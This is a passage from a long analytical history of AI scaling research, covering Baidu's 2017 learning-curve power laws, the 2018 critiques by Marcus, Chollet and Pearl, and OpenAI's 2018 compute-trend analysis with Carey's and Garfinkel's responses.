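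The evidence for a fixed slope was thin. Both word-prediction designs were recurrent, all the image networks belonged to one family, and translation had only one design. It is also hard to tell whether two fitted exponents differ. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law with a floor to the errors of image classifiers. Its predictions were accurate, but quite different combinations of floor, height and exponent could fit almost the same measurements. They concluded that one cannot meaningfully compare these exponents between curves, and recommended reporting the error at a given dataset size and how strongly it responds to more data.

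Baidu's formula has no constant term for irreducible loss. This makes its exponents more stable, but if some of the loss is irreducible, they look shallower than the exponents for the reducible part. The word models, for example, had a loss of 3.37 nats. If 2.48 nats of that were irreducible, only 0.89 would be reducible, and an exponent of −0.066 for the whole loss would correspond to about −0.25 for the reducible part. Two designs with the same exponent in Baidu's table could therefore differ in how quickly they remove the reducible error.

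Hoiem's group also pointed out that the theoretical exponent of −0.5 need not hold when researchers adjust a model's settings to the amount of data. Baidu did this by choosing a new network size for each shard, which may be one reason the combined translation curve was so much shallower than the curves for single networks.

Baidu's measurements support the claim that similar networks with similar tuning had nearly parallel curves over the range tested, but they do not show that the task alone determines the slope. Later language models do not settle whether it does. OpenAI's 2020 experiments with transformers gave an exponent for data of about −0.10, steeper than Baidu's −0.066 for recurrent word models, but the text and vocabulary were different too.

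### Limits of the measurements

The word models had a vocabulary of only the 10,000 most common words in their dataset, which contained about a billion words of English. This kept the computation manageable but removed much of the difficulty of rare words, which explain shallow exponents in Hutter's toy model. Word prediction still had the shallowest slope of all the tasks, so rare combinations of common words may matter as much as rare words.

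On large shards, many networks had higher error than the power law predicted. The gap began to appear at 10% of the dataset for the word models and 2% for the character models. The researchers took this as a sign of poor training settings and searched for better ones. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the tuned word models had error equal to the prediction or just above it.

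This was useful engineering advice, and it anticipated the later practice of treating a departure from a scaling law as a possible bug. It also weakens the test of the power law. If researchers tune a network harder whenever its error is above the line, the final points tend to form a straight line. The improvements were real, since the error was measured on unseen examples. But equal tuning on the smaller shards might have lowered their errors too, making the slope shallower.

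Hardware also limited the experiments. The largest runs often exhausted a GPU's memory, and the longest took six weeks. The word models used at most 40% of the dataset and the character models at most 4%.

The paper also left out two things that became central to later scaling research. It never varied data and model size independently to fit a single formula for both, which Rosenfeld and colleagues did in 2019. And it measured only average error on the task each network was trained for, so its curves could not show whether a language model with a lower loss could do anything new. At the time, speech recognizers used language models to choose between similar-sounding transcriptions, a role that Greg Diamos, a co-author, later compared to that of a spell checker.

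### Projections to human-level accuracy

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos used the fitted curves to estimate what it would take to go beyond human-level accuracy. They set a target for each task by asking experts and consulting published estimates. They used the error exponent to calculate how much data each target required, and the model-size exponent to calculate how many parameters the model would need. They then estimated how long one pass through the data would take on a single processor similar to Nvidia's V100, a leading chip at the time, assuming it had unlimited memory.

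| Task | Best result then | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model size | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% error | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% error | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
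| ImageNet | 19.4% error | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

Images and speech looked feasible, since about 100 processors could complete a pass through the training data in a day. Language looked far harder, because the character model would need 146 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion characters of text, and the word model would need 24 billion parameters and 77 billion words.

The researchers then worked out how one might train the word model. A more efficient version of the network cut the ideal time for one pass from 84 years to about seven. Spreading the work over 1,024 processors reduced it to 6.2 days, including the time spent exchanging results and moving data in and out of memory. However, each processor would have needed about 126 gigabytes of memory, and the chip had 32. Dividing the network among groups of four processors solved this, and with 2,048 processors a pass would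 take 7.2 days. The plan used only about 15% of the chips' arithmetic capacity and relied on very large batches, which the researchers expected future training methods to make practical. By early 2019, members of the Baidu group had a rough engineering plan for a language model with tens of billions of parameters.

The Baidu researchers wrote the paper mainly for hardware designers and recommended chips with more memory for recurrent networks. They did not ask whether another type of network might use existing chips better, although Google had introduced the transformer in 2017.

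The projections went far beyond the measurements. Baidu had trained character models on at most about 140 million characters, but projected a need for 3.4 trillion, about 24,000 times as many. The measured curve covered only a 400-fold range. The target losses for words and characters were also close to the estimated entropy of English, where the curve should flatten. A formula without a floor is least reliable there and probably underestimates the data needed. The speech projection is also inconsistent with the published formula, which gives a growth in data of about 19 times instead of 33.

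Results from Google partially test the ImageNet projection. The formula predicted an error of 5% with 103 million images, but Kolesnikov's group still had an error of 12.5% after pretraining on 300 million. With 14.2 million images their error was 14.6%, whereas an exponent of −0.309 predicts 8.9% from their result on the standard ImageNet. The test isn't entirely fair, because the datasets differ in content and label quality and ImageNet has some irreducible error. Still, the slope Baidu measured on at most 800 images per category poorly predicted the error after training on far larger datasets of a different kind.

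### Reception and the question of priority

In 2018, some readers took the 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues as advice for businesses. The technology investor Nathan Benaich included it in a summary of AI news for the first quarter. The Morning Paper, a computer science research blog, then published a post that called the study "really wonderful" and suggested that it could affect company strategy. The post compared finding a good network on a small dataset to finding a product that customers want before expanding a business. It originally described more data as an exponential path of improvement, until a reader pointed out that a power law brings diminishing gains. The post did not discuss whether the same curves might lead to general intelligence.

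Years later, when scaling laws had become famous, Diamos made much larger claims. In Nutanix's podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), he said that while Baidu was developing its speech recognizer, a researcher named Jesse Engel varied all the system's settings and produced a plot showing a simple relation between accuracy, data and model size. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers. To find out whether the relation was real, they spent about a year trying to reproduce it on other tasks and "absolutely could not break it". He now calls the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence". His conference biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, says he discovered scaling laws and wrote the first paper on them two years before OpenAI.

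Diamos also said that Dario Amodei, a colleague at Baidu, understood the implications especially well and applied them to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Amodei later led the development of its successor, GPT-3, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Big Technology (2025), he joined Baidu in November 2014, later spent ten months at Google, and had moved to OpenAI by the end of 2016. He was the first-named author of *Deep Speech 2* but did not co-write the 2017 paper, which had nine authors.

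In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave a more modest account of his time at Baidu. He was new to speech recognition and had tried larger networks, more data and longer training, each of which helped. But he "didn't measure things precisely" and thought the effect might be specific to speech. He became convinced that it applied to language when he saw early results from GPT-1, which he dated to 2017. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he instead said that GPT-2 made him confident that scaling would continue to work.

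These recollections need not conflict, because a person can notice a trend years before relying on it. Baidu's laboratory also seems to have taken scale seriously at the time. In an interview with Fortune (2015), its head, Andrew Ng, attributed much of the progress in machine learning to more computing power and data, and called this "an unpopular opinion in academia". Amodei's experience there plausibly prepared him to expect gains from larger language models. His account gives less reason to think that the 2017 measurements led directly to GPT-2, since he had left Baidu before they appeared and credits OpenAI's own models with convincing him.

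Later recollections are unreliable on the details. Diamos dated the paper to 2016, a year too early, and said he eventually found a theoretical explanation, whereas the paper called its exponents unexplained. Amodei told Fridman that OpenAI's early-2020 paper "first showed it for language", but Baidu had published power laws for both words and characters two years earlier.

Who came first depends on which scaling law is meant. Cortes and colleagues fitted and extrapolated a power law for a neural network's error in 1993, so Diamos's claim is too broad. Baidu has the strongest case for being first to show that such laws hold for modern deep networks on several unrelated tasks, and to measure how model size should grow with data. OpenAI's 2020 paper added a direct formula for how a language model's loss falls with training compute. Baidu's exponents implied a rough version of that formula,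 and its researchers came close to it in their 2019 projections but never wrote it down.

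## The 2018 arguments that deep learning was near its limits

In December 2017, the month Baidu published its power laws, François Chollet wrote that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. Chollet was a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Gary Marcus quoted the remark at the start of *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, released on January 2, 2018. Marcus was a psychologist at New York University who had founded a machine learning company that Uber later bought. The paper lists ten limits of deep learning and suggests that the field may be approaching a wall.

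Marcus accepted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for techniques other than deep learning. But real data are finite, so a useful system must handle cases unlike those it has seen. He distinguished interpolation, which fills the gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them, and argued that neural networks were good only at interpolation.

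His own evidence dated from 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers for training. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last digit was never 1 during training. Adding units or layers did not help.

### Marcus's ten limits

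Marcus saw many of the ten limits as extensions of this weakness. One was deep learning's need for large amounts of data. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Readers can immediately say whether they have one, but deep learning, he argued, could not learn from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

Another argument was that deep learning systems transferred their skills poorly to slightly different situations. DeepMind's game-playing system appeared to have learned that tunnelling through the wall was the best strategy in the Atari game Breakout. But when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen, a newer version of the system failed. Marcus concluded that the system had never learned what a wall or a paddle was.

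Marcus also thought that networks handled hierarchy and open-ended inference badly. They treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words, although its meaning depends on how phrases nest inside each other. A system that cannot distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom. He thought networks also made little use of prior knowledge. A network that learned to predict whether towers of blocks would fall had to approximate Newton's laws from pixels. He doubted that such systems could answer questions like whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

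He observed that a network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but has more trouble learning that growing up causes both.

The other four limits concerned trust. Networks were opaque because their millions of parameters had no labels a person could interpret. They also depended on a stable world, and Marcus expected them to fail as Google Flu Trends had, which estimated flu cases from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. They were easy to fool, and researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Finally, they were hard to engineer with because nobody could guarantee that a component would keep working on new data.

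Experiments supported Marcus's claims about transfer and fooling, but on common sense and causation he mainly noted that few people had tried to apply deep learning, which could explain the lack of success. He proposed keeping deep learning and combining it with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules, such as the equation f = ma, to variables.

### Tests of composition and reading

Much of the support for his argument came from two experiments from 2017. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks could recombine familiar words. Their artificial language, SCAN, had 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, meant jumping two times. They trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks on some commands and tested them on others.

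| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Those that needed longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations containing "turn left", after training on the bare command | 90.3% |
| Combinations containing "jump", after training on the bare command | 1.2% |

The networks did well with "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurred in other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas jumping occurred only with the bare command "jump". When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations containing "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A person who understands "jump" and "run twice" should understand "jump twice" without any such examples. Lake and Baroni suggested that this weakness helped to explain why networks required so much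 data.

Baroni soon co-wrote a partial correction, *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings et al., 2018), which showed that SCAN did not always test the kind of generalization it was meant to. Bastings and colleagues reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that success on one version did not guarantee success on the other. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

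Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program drafted the sentence by changing some of the question's names, numbers or descriptive words, inventing an answer and turning the result into a statement, and people then corrected the grammar. One paragraph included the fact that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When they added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system named Dean as the 38-year-old.

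Across 16 systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100, on a scale that measures word overlap with the correct answer. Strings of words assembled without regard to grammar reduced the average for four of the systems to 6.7. Both attacks selected the text that lowered a system's score most. With one sentence chosen at random instead, the same four systems' average fell from 75.7 to about 43, while people's fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

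Systems with higher ordinary scores did not always score higher under attack. The main attack lowered one system's score from 80.0 to 34.2 and another's from 69.3 to 37.8. This matters for scaling laws because learning curves track ordinary scores.

### Arguments that scale would not help

These experiments showed what particular networks could not do. Chollet went further in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), on The Keras Blog. He described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that works only where training examples densely cover the space of possible inputs. He imagined millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it. Even with this data, he wrote, nobody could train a network to read a description and produce the code. He argued that programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of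 reach "no matter how much data you throw at them", and that adding layers and data could help only superficially.

Chollet called what networks did "local generalization". A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can use physics to do it in a few attempts. He called this human ability "extreme generalization" and thought machines might achieve it by learning to write programs.

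Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, gave a different reason in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). As Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) summarizes it, human-level AI cannot emerge from "model-blind" learning machines that ignore causal relationships. To use Marcus's example of height and vocabulary, suppose a table lists only these two facts about each child. With a million more rows, one could measure the correlation more precisely, but neither the extra data nor a larger network would reveal whether making a child taller would teach it new words. Different causal explanations predict the same table, so choosing between them takes an experiment or outside knowledge.

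In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) granted that developers could give a system almost any level of skill at a given task with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in people, who have to learn the game with a general-purpose mind, but not in a program built or trained for chess. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

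To measure it, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, and Chollet knew of no machine learning method, including deep learning, that could make meaningful progress on them. But he called his claims about what a solution would imply "highly speculative" and warned that it might be possible to solve ARC through shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

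### The replies, and the fear of an AI winter

Thomas Dietterich, a former leader of the main American AI society, answered Marcus within days in a series of tweets. In the first, reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, he complained that Marcus had barely addressed successes such as translation. According to Synced, he added that networks learn internal representations as well as mappings from input to output, and that their translations were better than anything symbolic AI had produced. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Dietterich "exactly right" and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had ever made was "exactly zero".

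LeCun also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples. This objection became important because later language models learned mostly from unlabelled text. However, Marcus had discussed systems that learn without labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. He thought them useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference".

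Some leaders of the field also had doubts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter. At a conference in Montreal that October, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio agreed that progress in deep learning research had slowed, Synced reported.

Marcus feared that excessive promises would bring another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like the one that followed a critical British report in 1973. He pointed to disappointing chatbots and to M, a personal assistant that Facebook had launched with much publicity and then scaled back. If driverless cars also disappointed, he wrote, the field could suffer a sharp downturn. His warning concerned investors' expectations and did not depend on whether larger networks would work better.

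### Missing abilities and permanent limits

Participants in the debate often conflated the claim that the networks of 2018 lacked an ability with the claim that larger networks of the same kind would lack it too. A single experiment can establish the first claim. Establishing the second requires either tests showing that performance does not improve with network size or amount of data, or a theoretical reason why it cannot.

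Jia and Liang claimed only that existing systems failed. Lake and Baroni also wrote about current models, and suggested several ways to improve them. Marcus qualified most of his headings with "thus far", but he implied that the limits would last when he wrote of a wall and called for different kinds of solutions. Chollet, in his 2017 essay, and Pearl, in his paper, stated outright that the limits would last.

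Evidence about scaling conflicts only with the claim of a permanent limit. A system can have high error and lack an ability today while still following a power law, because the law predicts lower error only for a larger system. A power law also predicts Chollet's "diminishing returns".

The critics had a little evidence that making networks larger might not help. Marcus had enlarged his networks in 1997 without success. Lake and Baroni varied the number of units per layer from 25 to 400, and the network that did best on longer sequences had only 50. But the networks were tiny even by the standards of the time.

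None of the main critics discussed the curves that Baidu had fitted. Chollet's essay and both 2017 experiments first appeared before Baidu's paper. Marcus published a few weeks after it, but his references include neither that paper nor Google's study of 300 million images. Chollet did not need to dispute the curves in his 2019 argument, because he already accepted that more data could increase a system's skill. The replies that Synced quoted did not mention the curves either.

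The fits would not have settled the argument, because Baidu tested its networks on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, which mainly measures what Marcus called interpolation. The fits cast doubt on the idea that error on such examples was about to stop falling, but they could not show whether a larger network would understand "jump twice". Marcus could have cited them in his favour, since they implied that language models would need vastly more text to halve their loss.

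### How the predictions stand in late 2026

Chollet's claim about programming was wrong. Programmers now routinely give an AI system a written description and get working software. Scientific reasoning is no longer out of reach either. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and a generalized version of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites both results as examples of how far the best models have come.

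Scale alone produced some of the missing abilities. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many parameters and much more training text. In 2020 it could use an invented word in a sensible sentence after reading a one-line definition, as in Marcus's schmister example. It had learned by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, and Marcus had expected that kind of training to bring no advance in open-ended inference.

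The progress in mathematics also depended on other methods. Developers train current models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let them reason at length before answering. The models can also use tools, including programs that check every step of a proof. Such a checker is a symbolic system of the sort Marcus wanted to combine with deep learning, so its use partly supports his argument. But the checker only verifies the proof, and a neural network does much of the work of finding it.

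The record on ARC is similarly mixed. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that the original puzzles challenged leading models for several years, until models trained to reason scored close to the maximum. Making networks larger had not been enough to reach such scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes progress to combining program synthesis, which Chollet had recommended, with methods that adapt a system to each puzzle as it works. It also finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which supports his view that a score alone gives little information about how well a system learns. Later versions of ARC are harder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version. It also warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class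 of puzzle more than general intelligence.

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up best. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. The researchers had built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but they still show that a model can have an ability without using it consistently.

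Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Other tests point to similar weaknesses. One example in *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a person whose head faces forward but whose eyes are turned to the left. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered all three times that the person was looking at the viewer. Tools help with some of these errors. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), letting models work through a visual problem as agents, in many steps, cut the number of misidentified objects and people from 181 to 147. The number of times they mistook objects that overlapped in the picture for objects that lined up in space fell only from 102 to 101.

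This is close to the reverse of what Marcus expected. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus in December 2018, he called deep learning "a terrific tool" for perceptual classification, but he thought its great weakness was inference. Naming an object is easier than judging where it is or which way it faces, so the current failures do not contradict his praise. But inference has improved far more than his argument suggested it would. Only 2 of the 136 question groups in Kelly and colleagues' test concern causes and hypothetical situations, and a planned category on structural analogies ended up empty. This may mean that failures of inference have become hard to find.

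Pearl was right mathematically that no amount of passive observation can decide between causal explanations that predict the same data. This limit constrains current models less than he expected, because their training text describes many experiments and explains causes, and agents can run experiments themselves. Marcus was right that training takes enormous amounts of data, although a trained model can now learn a new concept from a sentence. Networks also remain largely opaque.

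The AI winter never came, and investment grew far beyond its 2018 level. Marcus has continued to defend his position. He wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the same concerns again. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he argued that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", the phrase Chollet had used about vision and speech in 2017. LeCun, who had called Marcus's 2018 paper "mostly wrong", later criticized relying on language models himself. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) complained that LeCun was now repeating the 2018 paper's arguments.

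## OpenAI's measurement of training compute, May 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured how quickly developers were scaling up training and published the results in an OpenAI blog post, *AI and compute* (2018). They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all. Doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

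Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of a data centre, because they thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations. They counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation.

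### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts the arithmetic in the network. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success on ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps on each image. Each step is two operations. The total must then be tripled, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the answer. AlexNet's developers made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which gives:

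0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

The post gives 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from less rounded inputs, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

The second method was for papers that described the network in too little detail. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second each. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed a utilization of a third, based on their own experience:

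2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

They used both methods whenever they could, as a check, and in most cases they also confirmed the details with the systems' developers.

| System | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
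| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap in the table is about 40%, well within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. Their estimate for Google's translation system, one of the larger ones, was much rougher. The GPU method gave about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, but Google's production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data and made one pass through it instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times more compute. They multiplied by 32 as a compromise and entered 79.

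### The doubling time and its causes

The system in OpenAI's sample that used the most training compute was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Compute grew about 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, in the 61 months between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, which gives a doubling time of about 3.35 months. The published figure of 3.4 months comes from a line fitted through all 15 systems.

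Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time because the range is so large. If the 300,000-fold increase were too high or too low by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four periods according to the hardware that researchers used.

| Period | Hardware for large runs | Petaflop/s-days |
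|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | Results like those that followed hard to achieve |
| 2012 to 2014 | Mostly 1 to 8 GPUs, at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs, at 5 to 10 trillion operations a second | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | More chips in parallel, including Google's TPUs, built for neural networks | Up to about 1,900 |

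This growth came partly from faster chips, but mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers being willing to pay for them. Between 2014 and 2016, adding chips brought diminishing returns because processing more examples per update helps little beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, which OpenAI researchers measured later in 2018. Some researchers then got around this limit by making much larger batches work. Others used architecture search, which trains thousands of candidate networks, or expert iteration, in which a program such as AlphaGo Zero plays many games in parallel and learns from the moves that a search through possible continuations recommends.

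The trend describes the results that used the most compute, which were not always the most important. An appendix to the post lists influential results that needed little compute. The original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, and AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much.

In 2019, OpenAI published an addendum that extended the chart back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly matching Moore's law. At that pace, the growth between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years. Booms and slumps in AI funding had little visible effect on the older trend. However, the analysis left out expert systems, which do not learn from data and had attracted much of the money. The older estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. OpenAI recommended that governments fund more academic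 research, since some kinds of AI work were becoming too expensive for universities.

### Growth in an input

The chart shows how much compute developers used and when, but not how well the resulting systems performed. Its 15 systems classified images, translated sentences, transcribed speech and played games, so they had no common score to plot against compute. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but they did not fit a formula to show it.

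How much a given increase in compute improves a model depends on the compute exponent, which Baidu's measurements imply is about −0.20 for ImageNet and −0.039 for predicting words. If those exponents held over a 300,000-fold increase in compute and there were no irreducible error, the increase would remove 92% of the error on ImageNet but only 39% of the loss of a word model.

Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years. New companies were designing AI chips, and developers could combine methods of parallel training. Spending also seemed to have room to grow, since the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They acknowledged that cost and physics would eventually end the trend, and that past growth could not show how long the trend would last. But they argued that even a reasonable chance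 of rapid progress made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today", though this appeal changed few research agendas.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing kinds of hardware.

### Carey's limits and milestones

In July 2018, the forecasting project AI Impacts published *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), which calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. Ryan Carey was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The compute used in the largest training run was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated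 that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and asked how long costs would take to rise from there to the most that anyone might spend on one project.

| Who pays | Most they might spend | Time until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, about 1% of national output | 5 to 6 years |
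| The US government, if new hardware also made compute 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8 to 10 years |

The 1% figure comes from the Manhattan Project, which reached about that share of output at its peak. Carey's calculation mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the periods by less than a tenth. He stressed that the periods were upper limits and that the trend might stop sooner. By his estimate, Brockman's forecast was bold, since private companies would have dropped out before the five years were over.

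Carey also compared the trend with estimates of the computation in a human brain. If a learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's and had similar data and built-in knowledge, enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years should let it learn what an 18-year-old can. Published estimates of the operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25, with a median of 10^18. He put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

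| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain, lowest estimate | 200 | Already passed |
| 18 years of a brain, median estimate | 7 million | In about 3.5 years |
| 300 years of a brain, median estimate | About 100 million | 14 months later |
| 18 years of a brain, highest estimate | 7 × 10^13 | Not before it became unaffordable |
| The evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | Not before it became unaffordable |

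The 300-year milestone accounts for how slowly AI systems learn. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the best human players, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game.

Carey guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would need far less compute than evolution, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm. He could not say whether it would need more or less than the 300-year figure. General intelligence might take more examples than Go does, but an AGI could start with existing knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not. A simulation of the brain might also use far more computation than thinking requires. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, used this last point to argue for the lower estimates, which would put the milestones within about two years.

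Carey also offered a cruder test, by which anyone who thought AGI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect AGI to be more than six years away.

### Garfinkel's sceptical reading

In December 2018, Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's at Oxford, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that people were drawing the wrong conclusion from the trend. OpenAI had presented it as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, and Brockman had used it to argue that AGI might be near. Garfinkel pointed out that the post showed only that AI systems had used far more compute than people realized. The finding didn't change what those systems could do, so each increase in compute must have produced less progress than people had assumed.

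Suppose an observer had attributed the progress since 2012 to a sevenfold increase in compute, which is less than one tenfold step. If they then learned that compute had grown 300,000-fold, or about five and a half tenfold steps, they should conclude that each step contributed less than a sixth as much progress as they had thought. The discovery also meant that the growth in compute was less sustainable than it had seemed, for the reasons Carey gave. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, unless circumstances changed greatly, and the systems of that time to be disappointing.

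He considered this the natural reading, because people in other fields worry when inputs grow faster than results. Drug companies, for instance, spend exponentially more on research but produce new drugs at a steady rate. He accepted that AI would be an exception if there were a threshold of compute, such as the brain's, beyond which developers could quickly train systems to do much of what people do. But he doubted that anyone could show that such a threshold existed and that the trend would reach it in time. He added that the chart covered only the richest projects, and that progress might depend more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

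*On AI and Compute* treats capability as the product of compute and algorithm quality. If compute is much higher than expected, then either capability is higher than it looks or the algorithms are worse than people thought. Garfinkel's argument assumes that people can judge capability fairly accurately, which would mean the algorithms are worse. The post's author thought such judgements were too vague to rule out higher capability. In reply to a commenter, the author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if there were a reliable measure of progress towards human-level AI and people had already known the level and speed of progress on it.

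Garfinkel's reasoning was sound for anyone who had forecast AI by extrapolating visible progress, as many researchers did. It was weaker for people who already based their forecasts on compute and estimates of the brain. Neither side used a measured relation between compute and performance, such as the rough one that Baidu's exponents implied.

### What happened to the trend

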